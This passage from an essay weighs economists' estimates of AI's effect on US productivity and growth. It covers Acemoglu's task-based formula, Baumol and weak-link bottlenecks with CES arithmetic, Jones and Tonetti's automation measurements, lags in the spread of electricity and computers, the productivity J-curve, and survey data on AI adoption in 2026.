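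The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Generative AI already assisted about 3 percent of US work hours in 2024, about twice the 1.4 percent of work implied here, although AI does not do all the work in those hours. National statistics cannot confirm the estimate, because an effect of 0.1 percentage points a year is too small to detect in them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity still appears small.

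Korinek and colleagues also set out three scenarios for the start of 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. The TFP rows in the table come from simple multiplication, and the GDP rows come from their full model.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
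| Cost saving | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain since 2024 | 0.25–0.38% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.10–0.15 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| GDP relative to no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Acemoglu's estimate is close to the modest scenario, and Aghion and Bunel's is a little above the substantial one. Using Claude data more directly gives higher numbers. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic's Economic Index used the same framework to reach 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Conversations with Claude imply that it makes people about five times as fast, but Korinek and colleagues assume only about a quarter of that gain on a log scale, which means about 1.5 times as fast. Some discount is sensible, because a conversation does not show how long the user later spent checking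 and correcting the result.

### Objections to the formula

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, and optimists expect large ones. If tasks are complements, as most of these economists assume, this error favors the optimists, because the theorem's simple formula overstates the gain from a large change. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so further savings on those tasks matter less. In the substantial scenario, the exact TFP gain from cheaper tasks is 2.9 percent, compared with 3.2 percent from the simple formula. The formula would understate the gain only if people bought so much more of the cheaper tasks that spending on them rose. For a change as small as Acemoglu's, the error is negligible either way.

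The formula also counts only savings on work the economy already does. Applied to the early computer, it would have included the wages of the clerks the machine replaced but not the software industry that followed. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel accept part of this criticism and say their own estimate may be a lower bound because it ignores AI's help in producing new ideas.

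Acemoglu agrees that new tasks matter, and in the podcast episode *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026) he argued that AI developers should concentrate on creating them. But he doubts they will, because current incentives favor automation. This is a reasonable defense of a ten-year forecast, but it depends on his reading of the industry's incentives, and the formula provides no evidence for that reading.

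Both papers also treat the saving on each task as a one-time gain. Jones and Tonetti, in a study of past automation, explain why the gain might continue. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors studied. If AI took over the labor in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks and then improved at that pace, it would add another 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, it would add about 0.5 points.

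The defense is that ordinary growth already includes this effect. Jones and Tonetti find that, apart from the improvement of machines relative to people, productivity in US private business has barely changed since 1950. So this kind of automation has been producing the usual growth rate. AI raises growth above that rate only if it automates more work than earlier machines did, or improves faster.

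Leaving out capital has a larger effect on the estimates. When AI makes investment more profitable, firms build more data centers and equipment, which raises GDP without raising TFP. In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP. At those ratios, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP growth would mean about 1.6 to 1.8 points of GDP growth. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, also counts investment in software, data and other intangible assets, and estimates that AI will add up to 1 point a year to US labor productivity growth, according to the announcement of a talk at the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery.

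Acemoglu's headline figure leaves out capital because TFP measures what the economy gains from AI without saving and investing more. His estimate is less of an outlier for GDP than for TFP, since Korinek and colleagues describe the 1.6 percent GDP gain in their modest scenario as only slightly above his. Their model may overstate the role of capital, because they assume that investment responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They justify this assumption by arguing that investors around the world will pay for computing power.

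### What would raise the answer tenfold

Ten times Acemoglu's estimate would be a 6.6 percent rise in TFP over ten years. Bigger savings on the same tasks could not produce that. Even if AI did all the labor in the 4.6 percent of tasks he counts for free, his formula would give a rise of only 2.5 percent. Evidence that AI has become much faster or better at work it already does should therefore raise his estimate less than fourfold.

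The rest has to come from AI doing a wider range of work. If 40 percent of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI, and firms used it for 60 percent of those and halved the labor cost of the tasks they used it for, the gain would be about 6.4 percent, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. AI would then be doing 24 percent of all work, up from about 1.4 percent in mid-2026.

The most useful measurement would be the share of all paid work that people do with AI, weighted by wages. The share of firms that have adopted AI is a poor substitute, since a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses AI for only one task. The surveyed economists expect AI to assist 24 percent of work hours by 2030 in the rapid scenario, so many of them could already accept this part of the case.

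They would also need evidence from trials that the saving is real. These trials would have to take place in ordinary firms, cover work harder than customer chat, and measure the full cost of a finished job, including the AI system and the time people spend checking its output. A saving of about half across such a wide range of work would be enough.

A tenfold increase would still add only 0.7 points a year to TFP growth, and perhaps 1.6 to 1.8 points to GDP growth once capital has responded. In the extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 percent, AI does 30 percent of all paid work, not much more than 24 percent. The saving is also slightly larger, but the main difference is speed, since the change takes less than four years. AI's share of work would have to double a little faster than every two years from its mid-2026 level to reach 24 percent by 2034, ten years after Acemoglu's first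 version, and every nine or ten months to reach 30 percent by the start of 2030.

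## Why slow tasks hold back the whole economy

Acemoglu's formula counts the savings on the work that AI takes over, but the more work AI takes over, the more the gain depends on the work left to people. This is the main reason economists can imagine very capable AI without very fast growth. They describe the drag from the remaining work either as a Baumol effect or as a problem of weak links. These are different claims, and different evidence bears on them, though many writers treat them as the same.

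### Slow industries and slow steps

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise earn more in industries where productivity has grown. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, nursing and schooling as prices rise, these services take a growing share of spending and hold down growth in the whole economy.

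Suppose productivity grows by 5 percent a year in manufacturing and not at all in services. When people spend half their money on each, overall productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year. Once manufactured goods become so cheap that they take up only a fifth of spending, overall growth falls to 1 percent a year, even though neither industry has slowed down.

Weak links arise within production when a product needs every one of its steps. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) retells the usual example, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Better engines could not have made up for the seals. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. Jones applies it to research, where computers can invert a matrix almost instantly but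 a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The Baumol effect depends on what people want to buy, so it would weaken if they were content to replace concerts and human care with cheap substitutes made by AI. Weak links depend on how production works, and no change in taste would let a hospital replace its nurses with faster scans. Jones uses radiologists as an example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to how much they do besides reading scans.

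### The arithmetic of complements

Economists usually describe both effects with the same formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that the economy performs, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. To model Baumol effects, Yᵢ can instead be the output of an industry. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks as the task becomes more abundant. If the task were infinitely abundant, its term would disappear and total output would depend only on the other tasks. If σ were 1 or more, an infinite amount of any one task would make total output infinite.

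With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simple:

1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ

Travel times add up in the same way. If a trip consists of a half-hour drive and a half-hour walk, even an infinitely fast car would only cut the total time in half.

If tasks accounting for a share *s* of all costs become free, their terms disappear, 1/Y falls to 1 − *s* times its old value, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). This assumes that the people and machines that used to do those tasks now sit idle. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, those tasks get all of the economy's inputs, up from a fraction 1 − *s*. The output of each then rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*), and total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)².

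Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent, or by 4 percent if programmers and their equipment found other work. Making half of all work free would double output, or quadruple it if the freed workers and equipment moved to other tasks. For other values of σ, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if freed inputs stay idle, or 1/(1 − σ) if they move. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level.

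| Share of costs that becomes free | Inputs idle, σ = 0.3 | Inputs idle, σ = 0.5 | Inputs move, σ = 0.3 | Inputs move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 72 | 400 |

The small gains that skeptics often cite come from the columns that assume freed inputs stay idle. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's 2026 essay in which replacing all cognitive labor, taken as half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19 percent. That matches σ = 0.2 with idle inputs. With the same σ, the gain would be 138 percent if the freed inputs moved to the remaining work. A dismissed accountant cannot become an electrician overnight, so the smaller figure may be a fair guide to the first few years. Over decades it is much too low, since people who left farming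 did not stay idle.

These gains raise the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long they take. A fourfold gain over 15 years is growth of 9.7 percent a year. Over 50 years it is 2.8 percent a year, which might not seem unusual. In either case, the boost to growth ends when the change is complete, unless machines take over more of the remaining half.

If machines take over a steady fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, and the capital and labor shares stay constant, this adds about *x*/(1 − σ) to annual growth in output per hour. Halving the number of human tasks in 15 years means an *x* of 4.6 percent. The gain from automation is smaller when σ is low, meaning that tasks substitute poorly for one another, but even if they could not substitute at all (σ = 0), automation would still add *x*. Fast enough automation therefore produces fast growth however poorly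 tasks substitute for one another, as long as there is work left to automate.

### Measuring past automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. In their model, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Without full automation, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes the result, the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth. The three economists assumed a path for automation, so they could not say how quickly the remaining work would shrink.

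In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much work machines have taken over. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarizes sources, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each part of the US economy. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in successive decades. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

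They combined these estimates with official data on output, capital, labor and income shares. They also had to assume that the newly automated tasks used at least as much labor as the average remaining task. This is plausible if machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

With σ set at 0.3, machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines earned 35 percent of income on average, so this gap accounts for about 1.3 points of annual TFP growth, slightly more than the actual total of 1.2 percent.

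Jones and Tonetti find that 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost if machines had improved exactly as they did but had never taken over a task that people were still doing in 1950. The reason is the vanishing term in the CES formula. As machines got better at the same few tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. With so small a share, further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to TFP.

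The same exercise gives smaller losses in individual industries, where the freeze mostly begins in 1987. The losses are 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers.

This is the best evidence that weak links mattered in the past, but it depends on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result essentially disappears. The loss of TFP growth is 57 percent with σ = 0.1 and 134 percent with σ = 0.5, and in the second case TFP would have fallen. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that the freeze removed essentially all TFP growth, and they called the reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their own results.

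The AI tool also estimated how automated a task had been in, say, 1957 from whatever sources it could find. A panel of economic historians would be a useful check on those estimates.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. They ran the model with two sets of numbers.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as quickly as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes around 2060.

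Jones's later slides, from May 2026, barely change the slow simulation but raise growth in the fast one to 13 percent in 2040. So one of the two main scenarios has double-digit growth within 15 years, although people often cite this work as a reason to expect little acceleration.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual trend. The US economy has not followed that path, so the scenario makes more sense as a description of what happens after the whole economy begins to behave like the computer industry. The simulated explosion comes 40 years after that change, whenever that happens.

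Jones and Tonetti also varied how far automation can go. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes in both simulations. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth still explodes in the fast simulation, but in the slow one it climbs very gradually toward 19 percent a year. In the slow simulation, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so someone watching GDP during that time could not tell whether the last weak links were permanent.

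### Replies from the optimists

Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates investment in AI and its effects on output, also treats tasks as complements, so slow tasks limit output in the model too. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can still exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of useful tasks. Explosive growth requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. In a more cautious version of the model, with less investment, uncertain investors and workers who cannot switch tasks, growth is 12 percent when 40 percent of tasks are automated.

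GATE uses a σ of about 0.6, twice the value in Jones and Tonetti's main calculation, but the difference in how quickly work is automated matters more. By the simple formula above, making 30 percent of all work free with σ = 0.6 multiplies output by about 2.5 once the freed inputs have moved. If this takes five years, output grows by 20 percent a year, but if it takes 30 years, output grows by only 3 percent a year. With σ = 0.3, growth over five years is still 11 percent a year. GATE is much more detailed than this formula, but its fast growth also occurs within the first few simulated years.

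The speed of automation is the weakest part of the GATE model. GATE puts the optimal level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, when one of the largest real commitments was $500 billion spread over several years. Its default growth forecast for 2027 is 23 percent, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They present the model as a source of qualitative lessons. Its lesson that partial automation can produce rapid growth is sound if the automation is also rapid, but GATE is poor evidence that it will be.

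Another criticism is that, in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines on all tasks at the same rate. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply to their January version, Coey (2026) points out that companies have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that hold everything else back. Scarce tasks are expensive, so whoever automates them can earn a great deal.

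*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) formalizes this idea. In its model, machines improve by collecting data, and when tasks are complements, capital flows toward the tasks with the least data. The lagging tasks catch up, and automation keeps spreading. But firms have always had a reason to fix their worst bottlenecks, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects those efforts. The argument supports faster growth only if AI makes lagging tasks easier to automate than earlier tools did.

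Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labor that companies can expand by investing in AI. But Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely on any task where the machines are cheaper, so a digital worker is a machine in their terms. The difference is that Coey's machine would be good at many of the tasks that earlier machines could not do. Whether AI is such a machine depends on AI itself, so restructuring the model cannot answer the question.

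Coey makes a stronger point about work that people and machines do together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer doesn't improve a worker's performance on tasks that people still do. If AI makes nurses or electricians faster at the tasks that limit output, it strengthens the weak links without automating them. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

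In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and he attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects such robots around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later.

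The blogger is right that robots are important, but he dismisses σ too quickly. If machines did all human work, the economy would still need energy, land and raw materials, and σ would determine how much their scarcity limited output. He himself expects energy to be a limit after 2030.

He also argues that some human work, such as dementia care or professional sports, could resist automation without slowing industrial expansion. Such work may not be a weak link, since building a power plant doesn't depend on it. The Baumol effect could still hold down GDP growth if people spent much of their new income on care and sports.

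Using a model centered on research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about speed in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

### How economists estimate σ

Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly. Economists usually estimate the elasticity between capital and labor instead, from how firms respond when one becomes more expensive. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms then use about 3 percent fewer workers per machine, the elasticity is about 0.3.

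Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis in which Sebastian Gechert and colleagues favor an average of 0.3, a study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, and a recent paper in which Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms use more machinery for the tasks that machines already do, and they also automate additional tasks. The estimates capture both responses, while σ describes only how well one task can substitute for another.

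On this reasoning, the meta-analysis is consistent with a σ of at most 0.3, while the other two studies are consistent with values closer to GATE's 0.6. According to Bayesian Investor, Jones and Tonetti have since moved to 0.2. They also point to the falling share of income that goes to computers, which is expected if σ is below 1 and computing becomes abundant.

All of these estimates come from modest changes in prices and from machines that could each do only a narrow range of tasks. Using them to predict what happens when half of all work becomes nearly free is a big extrapolation. Substitution might get easier as firms redesign their products around what AI does well, or harder once firms have used up the easy adjustments.

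The effect of new products is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, so people cannot shift their spending toward new things that machines can make unaided. They report that a version with new varieties of goods gives many of the same predictions.

### What would show weak links giving way

A better estimate of σ would be of limited help, because rapid growth would require much faster automation than in the past whether σ is 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose that output per hour grew by 10 percent a year, the capital and labor shares stayed constant, and the rest of productivity growth continued as in Jones and Tonetti's accounts. Machines would then have to take over about 8 percent of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.1, about 7 percent if it is 0.3, and about 5 percent if it is 0.5. All three rates are at least three times the historical rate of 1.7 percent.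 At 7 percent a year, machines would take over half of the remaining human tasks in ten years, compared with 41 years at the historical rate.

The key measurement is therefore the pace of automation. Anthropic's researchers estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of paid work in mid-2026, up from almost nothing two and a half years earlier. Even if AI had fully automated all of that work, the pace would have been only about 0.6 percent of human work a year. Their extreme scenario, in which AI's share reaches 30 percent by the start of 2030, requires a pace of about 10 percent a year.

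For Jones and Tonetti, a sustained rise in the automation rate to 4 percent or more across the whole economy would support their fast simulation, since they find roughly that rate for computers. A single industry reaching that rate would not support it, because software and computers already have.

It also matters which tasks machines take over. If AI gets better only at coding and writing, the formula predicts ever smaller gains, however good the systems become. Weak links would be holding the economy back less if productivity began to rise quickly in industries where it has long been slow, such as nursing, construction and teaching, and if their prices stopped rising relative to those of manufactured goods. Prices may be the better guide, because statisticians measure the output of many of these services badly. Within a firm, the sign would be that finished products arrive faster by roughly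 as much as individual steps speed up. If a software company's programmers write code five times as fast but the company releases only slightly more software, another step is still holding it back.

Jones says an acceleration would require automating the "vast majority" of weak links. Jones and Tonetti also name particular jobs that they expect people to go on doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires. Rewiring is the clearest test, since an expanding economy certainly needs electricians. If robots could rewire old buildings in the early 2030s as reliably as electricians and for less money, that would remove one of the main reasons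 to believe the slow simulation.

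## How long new technologies take to spread

Even when AI can do a task, output changes only once people use it. Engineers first show that a technology works, then firms buy it, workers come to use it for much of their day, and finally firms reorganize production around it. The time this takes, called the diffusion lag, was the reason the surveyed economists gave most often for expecting modest growth. News about AI mostly covers what it can do, and adoption statistics mostly measure who has bought it, but in the two best-known historical cases, electricity and computers, the large gains in output came when firms reorganized production.

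### Factory electrification

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the electric motor the standard example of a technology that spread slowly in a 1990 article. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. By 1900, only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post on David's work.

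*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why factory owners waited. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts that drove all the machines. Owners who bought electric motors usually attached them to sections of the old shafting, so that each motor drove a group of machines. They kept the building and its layout because it did not pay to scrap a plant that still worked.

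In the 1920s, firms building new plants gave each machine its own motor. The buildings no longer had to support overhead shafts, so firms could make them light and single-story and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Materials moved through the plant faster, and managers could alter one department without stopping the others.

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, so most of the investment in electrification came before most of the productivity gain.

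Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, so part of the 40-year wait was for affordable power. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before, which gave firms a strong reason to save labor. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of reorganization, cheaper power and higher wages. The surge was concentrated in factories. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year.

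Computers also took years to raise productivity growth. In 1987, six years after IBM launched its personal computer, Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up only around 1995. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) notes that much of the revival came from retail, where computers had transformed logistics and inventory management.

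### Measured adoption lags

Economists may remember electricity and computers because these technologies were unusually slow to pay off. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) looks for a general pattern across 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, and infers the lag from the curve of the country's use over time. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010), with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries account for 18 percent.

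The lags shortened throughout the two centuries, well before the digital era. The paper estimates that the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, according to a summary reproduced by the Foresight Institute. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extends the sample to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years.

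None of these averages is a good forecast for AI in the United States. They include poor countries, and the downward trend cannot stay linear, since it would reduce the 47-year lag to zero in 110 years. The lag also covers only the time before a technology arrives, and AI has already arrived. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, separates the date of arrival from the intensity of use. It finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, so quick arrival does not guarantee intensive use.

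### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a firm takes work that official statistics mostly miss. When employees build a new office, statisticians count the building as output, but when they redesign procedures or train their colleagues, statisticians count their wages as a cost and leave out what they produced. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modeled how this omission distorts productivity figures while a technology spreads.

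Suppose a firm's staff work 200,000 hours a year and produce goods worth $10 million. For three years, they spend a tenth of those hours redesigning the firm's procedures around AI. From the fourth year, they spend all their hours making goods again, and output per hour is a fifth higher than at the start.

| | Before | Years 1–3 | Year 4 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours making goods | 200,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
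| Hours reorganizing | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Measured output per year | $10 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| Unmeasured investment per year | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| Measured output per hour | $50 | $45 | $60 |
| True output per hour | $50 | $50 | $60 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year, although the staff produce as much as before if the new procedures count as output. Measured growth is correctly zero in the second and third years because the hidden investment is no longer rising. In the fourth year, measured productivity jumps by 33 percent, although the true gain is 20 percent. On a chart, the dip and later rise look like a J.

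Measured TFP is also distorted, because the firm now owns $3 million worth of new procedures, which are a kind of capital. If that capital has to earn $600,000 a year to cover its cost, $600,000 of the extra $2 million of output is the return on that investment, and only $1.4 million is a gain in TFP. Statisticians who cannot see the investment attribute the full $2 million to TFP.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimate that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official level.

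A J-curve can be used to explain away any weak data. In an August 2026 essay, Syverson writes that the period of understatement can last well over a decade, and that even persistently slow productivity growth would not show that AI was having no effect. This is true, but it means a believer in AI could dismiss disappointing figures until the late 2030s. A J-curve claim is testable only if it includes a date for the upturn and an amount for the hidden investment.

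A J-curve could hide a moderate acceleration for several years, but not double-digit growth. Suppose measured output grows by 2 percent a year while true output grows by 3 percent. After five years, hidden investment must have risen by about 5 percent of GDP, which is a lot of reorganizing but conceivable. If true output grew by 10 percent a year instead, hidden investment would have to reach about 46 percent of measured GDP, and people would surely notice nearly a third of the economy's true output going into new procedures.

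A different objection, from a reader's comment on Syverson's essay, is that the curve should not be smooth, because factories in David's account gained nothing until their owners rebuilt them and then gained a great deal at once. That overstates the case a little, and thousands of firms rebuilding in different years would still produce a fairly smooth national curve. But the commenter's point does mean that small gains at firms that have only added AI to their old routines are a poor guide to what reorganized firms might achieve.

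### Adoption in late 2026

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of US businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 25.0 percent a year later, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether this would affect the answers, but the first two results were close to the previous ones.

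These figures give each firm equal weight, regardless of size. Willison's chart of the same survey shows that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September, based on data from the payments company Ramp. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that these data cover only the businesses in Ramp's sample, so the Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy.

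The best source on generative AI adoption by workers is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and colleagues base on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The May figures in the table come from *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026).

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 45.2% | 40.5% |
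| Work hours spent using it | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Some of the drop may be noise, but AI use has grown little for a year. The share of workers using AI was already 40.7 percent in November 2025, and The Economist reports that the share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025. More firms are using AI, but the typical worker hardly uses it more than before.

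In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they did with AI. People use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it.

Firms show little sign of reorganizing around AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey predates most of the AI progress of 2026, so its results may be out of date.

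The time AI saves depends heavily on how intensively workers use it. If 40.5 percent of workers save 2.1 percent of all work hours, extending the same use to every worker would save about 5 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the workers who would benefit most tend to adopt first. Even a 5 percent saving would be a one-time gain, worth 1 percentage point a year if it took five years to arrive.

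### Computers and the internet at the same age

According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent adoption at work in a third of the time that personal computers took. Bick, Blandin and David Deming earlier found that about 40 percent of adults used generative AI, at home or at work, two years after its mass-market launch, compared with about 20 percent for the internet after two years and about 20 percent for personal computers after three.

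This comparison somewhat favors AI, because someone who asks a free chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user. When a worker had a computer on the desk in 1990, the employer had probably paid thousands of dollars for it, which suggests that the employer had plans for it.

### Why AI might spread faster

Much of what slowed electrification does not apply to AI. Firms can use it on the computers they already own, without waiting for a building to wear out. Workers can give it instructions in plain language. Unlike a dynamo, AI can also help with its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or training the staff. Carollo and colleagues point to evidence that new models complete longer and longer software tasks, so this help should improve.

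The adoption figures support the first two points, but they mostly concern buying and trying. The argument about help with installation is more important because it bears on reorganization, but it has little evidence so far. New firms could also speed up adoption, since a company that starts out with AI has no old routines to replace. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use at younger firms, although young firms usually need years to take much business from established ones.

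Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in safety-critical areas the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention.

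Their 2026 essay announces a research program, so it offers examples rather than measurements. Bick and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Ratings of which tasks AI can help with explain only 7 to 44 percent of the variation in its use across tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than the ratings predict, perhaps because of limited technical skills, compliance rules and data privacy. People with a lot of autonomy in their work tend to use it more. The ratings are imperfect, but they should predict use better if capability alone determined how quickly AI spreads.

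AI can remove some of these obstacles by writing the missing software and teaching clerks to use AI, but it cannot by itself change who is liable for a mistake or persuade a regulator to accept a shorter trial. Optimists reply that a sufficiently capable AI would make delay so expensive that institutions would give way. The example of self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues say meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers, suggests that this can take a while.

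### What would break the historical pattern

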